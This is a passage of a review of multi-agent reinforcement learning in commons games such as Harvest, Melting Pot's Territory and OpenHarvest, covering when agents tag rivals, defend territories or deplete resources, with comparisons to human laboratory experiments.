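Then the agents became so good at harvesting, each taking apples as fast as it could, that the stock had no time to recover. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had moved at random. In a typical episode from this phase, no apples were left after about 500 steps.

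The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. When few apples were left, an agent could gain by tagging a rival that was about to take one. Agents first fired in these situations, and later also fired when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their levels before the collapse.

### Why fighting restored the stock

A tagged agent eats nothing for 25 steps, so frequent tagging reduces the number of agents harvesting at any moment. Suppose four agents in the plus-shaped patch each eat one apple every 20 steps. Together they take 0.2 apples per step, twice the most the patch can produce. The stock shrinks, and once it falls below three apples, regrowth drops by more than half and the patch soon dies. If tagging keeps two of the four from eating at any time, the other two take 0.1 apples per step, which the patch can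 roughly replace. The group then collects far more over the episode than it would have without tagging, although no agent has learned to eat more slowly.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to conflict, which reduced the number of active harvesters below what the map could support. To check the role of the beam, they trained agents in the same game without it. Those agents had a much lower sustainability score and often stripped the map before the episode ended.

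The comparison is good evidence that the recovery depended on the beam. But the smaller number of harvesters may not be the whole reason, because a beam can also make an agent avoid a patch that a rival is guarding. The patch would then last longer even if the rival rarely hit anyone. A game that removed agents at random, as often as the trained agents tagged each other, would separate the two effects.

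### How well the three phases replicate

Later results support the collapse more consistently than the recovery. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* reproduced both with deep Q-networks, though in a single run. The same researchers then trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates a policy using only its most recent experience. These agents overharvested and never recovered, even after prolonged training and under various settings.

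The researchers suggest that PPO agents get stuck because they learn from recent experience, which contains only greedy behavior once every agent is greedy. A deep Q-network, however, may still have steps from before the collapse in its replay memory.

That can't be the full explanation, because deep Q-learners don't always recover either. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten of them in Harvest for 10,000 episodes as the baseline for a study of reputation. Averaged over ten runs, the return per agent peaked at about 67 early in training and then fell to roughly 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. They report no later recovery. The baseline agents were less peaceful than the agents with reputations, so they were evidently tagging each other, but the tagging did not restore the stock.

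The versions differ in ways that could affect the results. In Wu and Silva's game, apples can't regrow on a square where an agent is standing, and agents see only five squares in each direction, compared with 20 squares ahead in the original. The original is also hard to copy exactly, because Perolat and colleagues give the length of the beam as 10 squares in one place and 20 in another, and a longer beam makes it easier to keep others away. Nobody seems to have tested which of these details determines whether a group recovers.

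### One agent with a beam

An agent that can keep others away from a resource has a reason to preserve it. In the plus-shaped patch, an agent with no rivals nearby should leave the last apple, because it will get all the apples that grow later. Perolat and colleagues wanted to see whether an agent in a group would learn to keep its rivals away.

In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. This gave it a large advantage, since the others could not remove it. The experiment was repeated with several random seeds, with one such agent in each run.

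The tagger learned to control a territory. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the other agents did, fired at those that entered, and collected more apples than they did. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory. The eleven others had most of the map and generally stripped it of apples.

Unsurprisingly, the only armed agent did best. It stayed in one area, used the beam to guard it, and harvested there at a rate the apples could sustain, rather than roaming the map and tagging whichever rival was closest to an apple. Neither guarding nor restraint earned any reward directly.

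The experiment does not show how easily territories form among agents with equal abilities. Perolat and colleagues say they had to provide the advantage to give an agent the chance to exclude others. If all twelve could fire, intruders could remove a guard for 25 steps and eat the apples it had saved. In the invented patch, a 3% chance per step of losing the last apple was enough to make saving it pointless.

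### Walls and the first learner's lead

Walls can make a territory easier to defend. In the next experiment, Perolat and colleagues let all twelve agents tag and varied the map instead. Three maps had the same apples in the same places. The first had walled regions with one entrance each, the second added two more entrances to each region, and the third had no walls. A fourth map also had single entrances, but the apples in one region were closer together and therefore grew back faster.

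Returns were more unequal on the maps with single entrances. An agent can guard one entrance with its beam, but when a region has three, rivals can get in behind it. To find out whether the same agent stayed ahead, the researchers picked the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its return through the rest of training.

| Map | Early leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Equal regions, one entrance each | faded later in training |
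| One richer region, one entrance each | lasted |
| Equal regions, three entrances each | none |
| No walls | none |

An agent chosen for doing well early on probably owes some of its lead to luck, so that lead should shrink afterwards. The lasting lead on the map with the richer region is therefore the more striking result. A likely reason for it is that an agent that learns to guard a doorway later can take over a region as good as the leader's on the map with equal regions, but not on the map where one region is better than the rest.

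Three of the maps had identical apples, so the food supply can't explain the difference in equality between them. Walls help an agent guard a region, but they also slow movement between regions, so harvests may be unequal because some agents are stuck in a crowded region. The comparison without the beam used only the open map. Running it on the walled maps too would show how much of the inequality comes from exclusion.

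### Reading a Schelling diagram

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to describe the incentives in a group of twelve players, because a two-by-two payoff matrix can't. Each player chooses one of two policies, and the diagram plots each policy's average return against the number of players who choose the first.

In an example from *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021), players either paddle or flail. If three of the other five players paddle and two flail, a player joining the group can expect a return of about 800 from paddling and 490 from flailing, so it has a reason to paddle.

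The diagram extends the ideas of greed and fear to larger groups. There is greed if the defectors' line is higher than the cooperators' line where everyone else cooperates, and fear if it is higher where everyone else defects.

For the commons game, Perolat and colleagues drew the diagram at two points in training to show the choice between a policy that uses the beam and one that does not.

After 3,000 episodes, a tagger had a higher expected return than a non-tagger whatever the others chose. Tagging was therefore the dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium had everyone tagging. But the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers, which leaves five taggers if the group had twelve agents, as in the exclusion and wall experiments. Agents free to choose would not keep this mixture, since each of the seven could do better by becoming a tagger.

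The diagram also shows how one agent's choice affects the others. After 500 episodes, when apples were still plentiful, each switch from tagging to not tagging lowered everyone else's return. After 3,000 episodes, and with more than five non-taggers, the same switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. A plausible explanation is that taggers with territories gain from having one fewer rival that can tag them, while the non-taggers must share the rest of the map with an agent that no longer removes any of their competitors.

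Tagging is therefore hard to treat simply as defection. Two peaceful agents did better than two aggressive ones in the Gathering dilemmas, but in the commons game some tagging helps the group by limiting harvesting that would otherwise destroy the food supply. Each agent still has an incentive to tag more than is good for the group.

The game also contains a dilemma about how fast to harvest. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) defined cooperators as agents that the game prevented from taking apples in sparse areas. Their Schelling diagram confirmed that the choice of whether to harvest those areas is a social dilemma.

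*OpenSocialJax* (2026) found the same kind of incentive in a related game, OpenHarvest, with five players controlled by the language model GPT-6-Luna. Instructions assigned each player the role of cooperator or defector. Defectors earned more than cooperators however many of the other players cooperated, so both greed and fear were incentives to defect. Because the instructions fixed the roles, the result shows how much each role earns but not which one the model would choose.

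### Human groups in a similar commons

The commons game resembles a series of laboratory experiments in which people collect tokens from a shared grid on a computer screen. An empty square refills faster when more neighbouring squares hold tokens, and never refills when none do.

In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) ran one of these experiments with 33 groups of five students, who could not talk to each other. In the first round, every group took all the tokens from the grid. This took 82 seconds on average, and the grid then stayed empty for about three minutes. The students collected about 180 tokens each, but could have collected about 540 by harvesting more slowly.

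Before the second round, 20 of the groups could vote to divide the grid into five equal plots. Each yes vote cost 50 tokens, and the rule took effect if at least three people paid. People could still take tokens from someone else's plot, but the computer detected one in ten of these thefts on average and fined the thief. Members of the nine groups that adopted the rule collected 278 tokens each, compared with 178 in the groups that voted it down, and their tokens lasted 290 seconds instead of 86.

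Because groups that adopt such a rule might already be more cooperative, the researchers imposed it on nine other groups. Their members collected 289 tokens each, about as many as in the groups that chose the rule. This suggests that the plots, rather than a prior tendency to cooperate, explain the result, even though the boundaries were easy to cross. The tagger in the commons game also kept its stock healthy once it had an area mostly to itself. But it took that area by force and left the others worse off, whereas the rule gave each person an equal share and the computer enforced it.

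People can also establish territories by talking. Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, found that groups without communication quickly depleted the resource, while groups that could talk face to face agreed on ways to divide the space and slow the harvest. Participants who had taken part in an earlier experiment with private plots tended to recreate them. The others needed an extra round to do as well, but they devised a wider variety of rules.

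In a later experiment, reported in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (Janssen 2013), groups of five could exchange text messages for four minutes before a harvest. Most agreed to leave single tokens alone so that the area could refill, the same restraint needed with the last apple in the invented patch. They also split the grid into the four corners and the middle. Most groups planned to grab everything in the last 30 seconds, when there was no future harvest left to protect.

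These agreements relied on people being able to check on each other. In some groups, participants could see only six squares in each direction. They were more likely to take isolated tokens when no one else was close enough to see them, and talking improved their harvests less than in groups with a full view. The agents in the commons game also see only part of the map, but they have no way to make promises to each other.

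In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) gave human participants a counterpart to the beam: a fine, which let them give up one token to take two from someone else. Fines without communication did not raise the group's harvest, but communication raised it by about 90 tokens per group in each four-minute period, from about 300. When people could not talk, fined participants could not tell whether the complaint was about how fast, where or how much they harvested, and they behaved no differently from anyone else.

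A tagged agent stops harvesting for 25 steps, which protects the apples even if the agent learns nothing from being tagged. Participants in the human groups kept harvesting after being fined. This difference may explain why tagging could restore the apples when fines alone did not help the human groups, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate this cause.

Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't negotiate, build consensus or appeal to an authority, which is how people usually solve these problems. They suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough, and point out that other organisms also manage shared resources. Trial and error was slow for their agents, whose harvest began to recover only after about 1,500 episodes, whereas human groups that could talk beforehand collected more than silent groups in their first four-minute harvest.

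## What do Melting Pot and other many-agent worlds add?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a group of agents and then watched the same group play. This doesn't show whether an agent that guards a doorway has learned to guard doorways in general or only to beat the eleven rivals it trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of test worlds that can distinguish the two. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the set from 21 worlds to more than 50 and changed some of the rules. Other researchers have put hundreds of agents into one world, or reduced a conflict to a single choice between fighting and giving way.

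### Training with familiar agents, testing with strangers

Melting Pot separates the physical world, called the substrate, from the agents in it. The substrate consists of the map, the objects and the rules. The designers make a scenario by adding a background population of agents they trained in advance, called bots. The agents under test are the focal population. They can train in the substrate for as long as their developers like, but they never meet the bots before the test and do not learn during it. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

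In a seven-player world, for example, five focal agents might play with two bots, which tests whether the group's habits survive a disturbance. Alternatively, one focal agent might join six bots and have to adapt to them. Another test, called universalization, fills every place with copies of a single trained policy. A group with one guard and six harvesters may do well in training but badly in this test, because no single policy in the group does both jobs well.

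For the 2021 benchmark, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE), once in each world. Each agent trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes of the usual length. The scores below come from agents that learned only from their own reward. For comparison, the researchers tested agents that act at random. They also tested "exploiters", which train inside the scenario itself and whose scores give a rough upper limit.

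These scores are old, and newer algorithms might do better. They are still useful for comparing one world with another, because the same three algorithms were run in all of them. Their main weakness for studying aggression is that they measure only returns. The 2021 paper gives no tagging rates, and the learning curves in the 2022 paper also plot returns, so readers have to infer the amount of fighting from the harvest.

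### Commons Harvest with and without doors

Commons Harvest is Melting Pot's version of the 2017 commons game. Apples still grow back faster when more apples remain within two squares, but they grow back more slowly than in the original.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step, 2017 | Chance of regrowth per step, Melting Pot | Average wait, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no regrowth |
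| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.025 | 40 steps |

In the invented plus-shaped patch of five squares, an agent that always leaves three apples now gets about 50 new ones in 1,000 steps, half as many as under the 2017 rule. An agent that leaves only one gets about 4 instead of 40. A nearly stripped patch therefore takes much longer to recover.

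If only the total return matters, an agent on its own has no reason to take the last apple of a patch until the episode is almost over, as Leibo and colleagues note. But their agents learned with a discount factor of 0.99, which shrinks rewards hundreds of steps away to almost nothing. In the plus-shaped patch, sparing the last apple until the patch has recovered to three, and harvesting only then, is worth about 0.8 of an apple now, compared with 1 for eating it immediately. So in a patch this small, even an agent with no rivals does better to eat the last apple. Restraint has to start while at least two are left, because letting the patch recover from two apples to three is worth about 3 apples now, compared with 2 for eating both.

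Commons Harvest comes in three forms. Open has no walls. In Closed, the apples are in rooms that one agent can defend. In Partnership, each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents. Sixteen agents played each form in the 2021 tests.

| Form | Apples per agent, three algorithms | Apples per agent, acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 16.1 to 16.3 | 30.0 |
| Closed | 50.6 to 99.4 | 0.3 |
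| Partnership | 19.0 to 21.1 | 0.2 |

In the Open form, agents that had trained for a million episodes collected about half as much as agents that had learned nothing. The three scores are so close that each group probably ate the 260 or so apples it started with and little else. This matches the "tragedy" phase of the 2017 game, but these agents didn't recover, as agents in that game did after about 1,500 episodes. All three algorithms learn mainly from recent experience, as PPO does, so the result fits the suggestion that such learners get stuck once every agent is greedy. The slower regrowth could also explain the lack of recovery.

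In the Closed form, the same algorithms collected three to six times as much as in the Open form. Ease of defense is not the only difference between the maps, because the rooms also make the apples harder to reach, as the random agents' score shows. Still, a large harvest over 1,000 steps requires agents to leave some apples unpicked, which is worthwhile only for an agent that can keep others out.

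The universalization test also hints that some agents held rooms while others went without. When copies of one policy filled all sixteen places, the average harvest in the Closed form fell by 43% for A3C and OPRE and by 21% for V-MPO, but it did not change in the Open form. A fall would be expected if only some of the trained agents had learned to hold a room, since a group of copies of an agent without that skill would do badly.

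The Partnership scores are close to those in the Open form. Leibo and colleagues had found in earlier trials that agents rarely learn to rely on a partner to guard the other door. To produce bots that could act as good partners in the test, they penalised bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then treated its half as a room with one door, guarded that door and harvested its own side sustainably. In the 2017 experiments, too, early leaders kept no lasting advantage when each region had three entrances. One agent can learn to exclude others from a place it can defend by itself, but there is little sign that agents learn to do this together.

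Instead of excluding others, agents could save the apples by taking turns in a room, which would also give everyone a share. Agapiou and colleagues write that they "have never seen agents spontaneously learn such a behavior". They think it would require a lot of trust, since an agent that leaves a full room has to count on getting back in.

The remark is an informal observation by people who have watched many such agents, and they did not test it experimentally. Melting Pot's main score would also give developers no reason to look for turn-taking, because it is an average. Suppose two of seven agents occupy the rooms and collect 140 apples each while the others get nothing. The average is 40, the same as if all seven took turns and collected 40 each. The equality score from the 2017 commons study would be about 0.29 in the first case and 1 in the second.

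### When removal is permanent

The cost of being hit varies widely across Melting Pot, so the same rate of beam use can mean very different things.

| World | What happens to the player that is hit or caught |
|---|---|
| Clean Up, where players must clean a river for apples to grow | out for 50 steps |
| Allelopathic Harvest, where players replant berries in different colours | frozen for 25 steps; a second hit within 50 steps removes it for 25 and costs it 10 reward |
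| Predator-Prey | out for 200 steps |
| Territory | out for the rest of the episode |

Territory is the harshest of these. Players claim walls by touching them or throwing paint at them. Once the paint dries, which takes 25 steps in the 2022 version and 100 in the 2021 original, each wall gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step. Two hits from the beam permanently destroy a wall. Two hits also remove a player in the 2022 version, while one was enough in the original. Anyone can then claim the removed player's walls.

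An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the value of an attack. An agent and its neighbour each have 20 dry walls, which earn 0.2 per step, worth 20 at a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the agent needs 50 steps to remove the neighbour, repaint its walls and wait for the paint to dry. The extra income is worth about 12. If the neighbour came back and recovered its walls 25 steps after the paint dried, the agent would keep about a fifth of that.

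Attacking also sacrifices less immediate reward than in Gathering, where an agent that is shooting isn't eating. In Territory, the attacker's own walls keep producing reward while it fights, but it risks losing all its future reward. If every fight eliminated one of the two players, an attacker would have to win about 62% of its fights to come out ahead. Defending itself well therefore makes a neighbour much safer.

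Players can also encroach without shooting. Flung paint travels two squares, so a player can claim the side of a double wall that faces its neighbour. Leibo and colleagues describe this as somewhat aggressive, though less so than using the beam, and a count of shots would not include it.

In one map, Territory: Rooms, each of nine players starts in its own room. The players can easily find a peaceful division, in which everyone paints their own walls and stays at home. But a player that breaks out to invade leaves its room undefended, which gives its other neighbours a reason to invade that room. Agapiou and colleagues warn that one greedy player can set off a wider conflict this way, and that the broken walls are lost to everyone.

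Two of the three algorithms seem to have avoided this in 2021. Agents trained with A3C earned 236 each and those trained with OPRE earned 220, which is what an agent would earn by holding about 25 walls for nearly the whole episode. Copies of a single A3C policy earned 230 in a test that Leibo and colleagues designed to expose overly aggressive policies. So agents that could have made lasting gains by force apparently left each other mostly alone. The rooms probably helped, because every player starts with its own, whereas walls in the 2017 commons game let a few agents shut out the rest.

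V-MPO agents earned only 54 in the same world. V-MPO agents trained on a shared reward earned 233, so they could evidently learn to paint walls, and fighting is a likely reason for the low score. Each algorithm was trained only once, so the results can't show whether V-MPO agents usually fall into conflict or whether this one group happened to.

Predator-Prey gives agents another reason to attack when the attack itself earns no direct reward. Predators earn reward by eating prey. They can also eat each other for no reward, and Agapiou and colleagues point out that a predator might do so to remove a competitor. They do not report how often this happens.

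Eating a rival predator can also backfire because, as in Wolfpack, a rival can help with the hunt. Prey are safe when more prey than predators are within three squares, so a predator can catch some prey only when other predators are nearby. On one map, predators do best by trapping prey at a narrow passage, and the prey escape more easily if one of the hunters is gone.

### Bots that researchers trained to be aggressive

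Many Melting Pot scenarios contain very aggressive bots. They are poor evidence that aggression emerges by itself, because the designers deliberately produced it.

For Territory, Agapiou and colleagues trained ordinary learners beside agents that received an extra reward for tagging. The ordinary learners got no such reward but also became quick to shoot, so they were used as the aggressive bots. These bots fight well and still try to claim walls. The researchers made two of the bots for Commons Harvest: Open the same way. For another scenario, they penalised every shot, which produced "pacifist" bots that never fire.

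In the 2021 procedure, the designers also ran each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected those that did not behave as intended. The bots in the finished scenarios therefore do not indicate how often a learner becomes aggressive, even under these training conditions.

The method does suggest, more narrowly, that a learner rewarded only for walls or apples can become aggressive if it trains among agents that shoot. This resembles the fear motive in Gathering. The method doesn't show whether any agent would have fired first without a reward for tagging. To find out, researchers could train the same learners with and without attackers rewarded for tagging, then compare the learners' tagging rates.

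What self-interested agents learn unaided is better documented for the commons than for Territory. Leibo and colleagues write that they knew before they began that groups of selfish agents strip an open field of apples, and that an agent inside a walled region can learn to tag invaders coming down the corridor and then harvest sustainably. They cite the 2017 commons experiments for the second finding, so Melting Pot does not count as an independent discovery of it.

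The benchmark does add a test of whether that defence works against strangers. In one scenario for the Closed form, four focal agents joined twelve bots that tag newcomers and guard rooms. The focal agents collected 34 to 81 apples each, or 65% to 87% of what they had collected among familiar agents, except for those trained on a shared reward, which collected fewer than 5. An exploiter that trained from scratch among the twelve bots collected nothing, probably because the bots tagged it before it could reach an apple, so it never received a reward to learn from.

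Defence worked less well in Territory: Rooms. When one aggressive bot joined eight agents trained with A3C, their average income fell from 236 to 186. When a single A3C agent joined eight aggressive bots, it earned only 27. An exploiter in the same position earned 273, more than the A3C agents had earned at peace. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best strategy there is often to wait for the bots to fight each other and then take the territory of those eliminated. The A3C agents had presumably met too little fighting in training to learn this.

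### Hundreds of agents

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) is software that can run much larger groups, with up to a million agents on one server. The agents share a single neural network, and each has a learned identity code so that they do not all behave alike.

One of the demonstrations is a game called gathering, which is separate from DeepMind's Gathering. Agents can eat food or kill other agents to keep the food for themselves. After training, they first rushed to the food, then tried to kill each other when two came close. This looks like the DeepMind result on a larger scale, but the paper is only a two-page description of the demonstration. It reports no attack rates and doesn't compare scarce with plentiful food. It also omits the reward values, so readers cannot tell whether killing earned anything directly.

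In *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted a MAgent world into a game called Survival or Survivor. They placed 160 pieces of food in the centre and ran 200-step games with two group sizes.

| | 230 agents | 630 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of food per agent | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Agents alive at the end | 227 | 490 |
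| Share killed | 1% | 22% |
| Food left | 0 | 0 |

In the smaller group, agents gathered food and almost never killed. In the larger one, agents near the food rushed in while those farther away started killing each other. Scarcity may have led to the killing by reducing how much food agents gave up when they attacked, as in the Gathering calculation, since an agent too far away to get any food gives up nothing by attacking.

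That reading is unsafe because the agents may have been rewarded for killing, in which case they were trained to do it. Khan and colleagues first describe a reward for killing that is smaller than the reward for eating, but later describe a small penalty for killing. The reported scores don't settle which is correct. Each piece of food gives a reward of 5, so all 160 together give 800, but the average reward with 230 agents is 946. Either the agents were also rewarded for something else or the figures are not what they appear to be.

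Another difficulty is that training adjusts one shared policy to increase the summed reward of all the agents. Food that one agent takes from another adds nothing to that sum, so the usual motive for removing a competitor is missing. A larger group also puts more agents within reach of each other, whatever the food supply. The researchers could have separated crowding from scarcity by increasing the food in proportion to the number of agents.

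### Learning to give way

When two agents repeatedly compete for the same food, constant fighting leaves both worse off. Many animals avoid this through a dominance hierarchy, in which one member of each pair usually escalates and the other usually yields. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues found in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that learning agents can develop these hierarchies too.

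In each episode of their game, six agents form random pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken, with no map, food or beam. An agent sees only who its opponent is, then plays "hawk" (fight) or "dove" (yield).

| | Other yields | Other fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Fight** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Against an opponent that fights 30% of the time, fighting gains 0.5 on average and yielding loses 0.6, so an agent should fight. Against one that fights half the time, fighting loses 2.5 on average and yielding loses 1, so it should yield. The better choice switches when the opponent fights about 38% of the time. A small early difference between two agents can therefore grow, because the one that fights a little more teaches the other to yield, which further raises the first agent's payoff from fighting.

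Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate groups with PPO. In the groups they examined closely, agents settled into stable relationships, fighting some opponents and yielding to others. Which agent ranked highest was arbitrary, and the 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair, about 98% of hierarchies among six agents would contain a cycle. An agent that was aggressive towards one opponent evidently tended to be aggressive towards others too.

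These hierarchies depend on agents recognising each other, as the researchers found when they gradually removed information about who the opponent was. Territory gives each player its own colour, so agents there could in principle learn whom to avoid. A low beam rate might then mean that weaker agents have learned to stay away from stronger ones, which is a less equal arrangement than mutual restraint.

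However, the payoffs favour hierarchy from the start. When one agent fights and the other yields, the pair earns 3 in total, compared with 0 when both yield. The game therefore doesn't meet the third condition for a social dilemma, which is that steady cooperation should earn more than taking turns at exploitation. In Gathering, two peaceful agents earn more in total than an attacker and its victim. Deference might still emerge there, because yielding can be better than fighting, but this experiment doesn't show that it would.

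### Language models in a shared orchard

Recent work has moved to agents that run on language models and to worlds whose rules the agents have to discover. *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026) extends Melting Pot's Commons Harvest and Clean Up in this way. In the orchard game, OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness. Hidden rules, drawn from about 60 million possible sets, determine how much each kind is worth and how fast it grows back. An apple that nobody picks eventually rots, and its tree then regrows after a fixed delay, whatever is growing nearby.

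Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps each, on the same map and with the same rules. They cannot talk to each other, but each keeps notes and carries a short list of lessons into the next trial. The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and several open models, first in teams of five copies of the same model and then in a mixed team. Each test covered three random versions of the game.

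Every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. Most stripped it early and earned little more than a simple program that eats every apple as soon as it can. With practice, the teams kept learning more about what the apples were worth, but they did not make the orchard last longer.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and its teams kept the orchard productive for much longer because the agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. The orchard lasted longest in the second trial, and then its lifetime shortened. Each agent's rivals were copies of the same model, and from the third trial on, the agents concluded in almost all their notes that restraint was not worthwhile. One agent wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

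This is the same reasoning as in the last-apple example, but written out in words. It also resembles the collapse in the 2017 commons game, although the reinforcement learners there took hundreds of episodes to reach that point, while Claude's agents went from restraint to grabbing in three trials. Reinforcement learners still overharvest too, as they did in Wu and Silva's 2026 runs of Harvest.

In the mixed team, one Claude agent played with four agents running on other models. The orchard disappeared as fast as it did in those models' own teams, and Claude no longer had a higher return than they did. It still picked apples at their most valuable stage, but it stopped leaving them to regrow.

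The results were different in OpenCleanup, the river game, where apples grow only if agents clean a river and anyone can eat them. The researchers measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with the effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the work. Five agents who clean equally score 5. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, the score is 2.5. For nearly every model, the score fell from trial to trial as agents observed others cleaning and switched to eating.

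In the mixed team, Claude kept cleaning even after it had noted that another agent never did. Its return was far lower than in a team of its own copies, while the agents that cleaned least gained the most. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. One agent can clean the river for all five, but it can't preserve an apple by leaving it uneaten, because the other four can still eat it. The 2017 agents that preserved their apples had a beam and a place they could defend. *OpenSocialJax* measures harvesting and cleaning rather than attacks, so it shows how language models deplete a commons but not whether they would fight over one.

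## Which changes to rewards, rules or learning make the attacks rarer?

The designer of the game sets the length of the time-out, the supply of apples and the number of doors, which all affect how often agents attack. Designers can also change the agents' rewards, the rules that bind them and how they learn. Many of these changes increase the group's harvest. Fewer experiments report the effect on tagging, and in some where the harvest rose, the agents used the beam as much as before, or more.

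### Rewarding agents for each other's apples

A prosocial reward gives an agent credit for the other agents' rewards as well as its own. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, start from a simple weighted sum:

$$u = w\,r_{\text{self}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

Here $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the agent's own reward.

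In the invented Gathering example without discounting, an attack left the attacker with 3 more apples overall and its rival with 5 fewer. With a prosocial reward that gives weight $w$ to the attacker's own apples and $1-w$ to its rival's, the attack is worth $3w - 5(1-w)$, which is zero when $w$ is 0.625. An agent that gives its rival more than 37.5% of the weight therefore has no reason to attack.

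A prosocial reward would not necessarily end tagging in the commons game, because some tagging there increased the group's harvest.

Sharing rewards also makes learning harder. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues warn that simply maximising the group's reward can produce lazy agents, and that misleading reward signals get worse as the group grows. If sixteen agents each receive the group's average reward, an agent that collects an apple gains only a sixteenth of a point, so it learns little about which of its actions helped.

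In the 2021 Melting Pot tests, a shared reward greatly increased the V-MPO agents' income in Territory: Rooms, but agents trained with a shared reward collected very few apples among unfamiliar bots in Commons Harvest: Closed.

Melting Pot scores only the agents under test, so they get no credit for sparing a bot. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also recording the bots' average return to see whether the tested agents harm them. This measure would help in studying aggression, because a group of agents can keep its own return high by attacking the bots.

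Wei and colleagues add a preference for equality to the weighted sum:

$$u = \big(w\,r_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 1, this is the plain weighted sum, and lower values of $\rho$ favour equal rewards. With equal weights, rewards of 8 and 2 are worth 5 when $\rho$ is 1, but only 3.2 when it is −1. Rewards of 5 and 5 are worth 5 in both cases. Wei and colleagues tested this in Harvest and the river game, Cleanup. Their agents earned more in total and shared it more equally than selfish or inequity-averse agents. These reward results don't show how often the agents used the beam.

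### Penalising unequal rewards

Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when it is behind the others, and usually a smaller one when it is ahead:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,\,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's reward on the current step, $N$ is the number of agents, and $e_i$ is a running total of the agent's rewards in which older rewards are weighted progressively less. Without the running total, an agent would count as behind whenever another agent ate an apple on that step. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

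They also changed the beam so that a hit in their version of Harvest reduces the target's reward by 50 and the shooter's by 1, but leaves the target in play. Shooting no longer gives an agent 25 steps alone with the apples, which was the main motive for attacking in Gathering. A selfish agent could still gain from shooting if its rivals learned to keep their distance.

The penalty can make fining worthwhile. Suppose four agents have recent totals of 2, and a fifth, which has just stripped a patch, has 8. Each of the four loses 5/4 × 6 = 7.5 per step, while the fifth loses only 0.05/4 × 24 = 0.3. If one of the four fines the fifth, its own total falls to 1 and the fifth's falls to −42. The fining agent's penalty drops to about 4.3, most of which comes from now being slightly behind the other three. The agent loses 1 once by fining, but its penalty is at first about 3 lower per step, until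 the totals fade.

The formula has no term for overharvesting, so the penalty protects apples only because the agent that collects more reward than the others in Harvest tends to be the one eating too fast.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with an actor-critic method. When all five were averse to being ahead, the harvest improved slightly. An aversion to being behind helped much more, and one agent with it was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Delaying the penalty removed the benefit, so the fines apparently had to come soon after the overharvesting. In Cleanup, the aversion to being behind did not help. Groups did well there when all five agents were averse to being ahead, with two agents doing most of the cleaning.

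The apples in Harvest lasted longer, but the agents lost a great deal of reward to fines, so the experiment doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Hughes and colleagues did not count the fines directly, but the count could be recovered from their data. Only apples and fines affect reward in the game, and each hit lowers the group's total by 51 points, so subtracting the group's total reward from the number of apples eaten and dividing by 51 gives the number of hits.

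The dependence on fines may also explain why inequity aversion failed when Altmann and colleagues tried it in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents can't fine each other. Their payoffs were R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. With the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from Harvest, exploiting a cooperator would be worth −0.15, still better than the −1 for cooperating with one. The strong aversion to being behind would lower the exploited player's payoff from −3 to −18. This would raise fear from 1 to 16, giving an agent that can't punish more reason to defect.

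### Agents with unequal opportunities

The formula treats any gap in reward as a problem, including gaps unrelated to behavior. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness over Equality*, using a Harvest game with ten independent deep Q-learners. Five received 0.5 for each apple and the other five 1.5, and a hit removed an agent for 25 steps.

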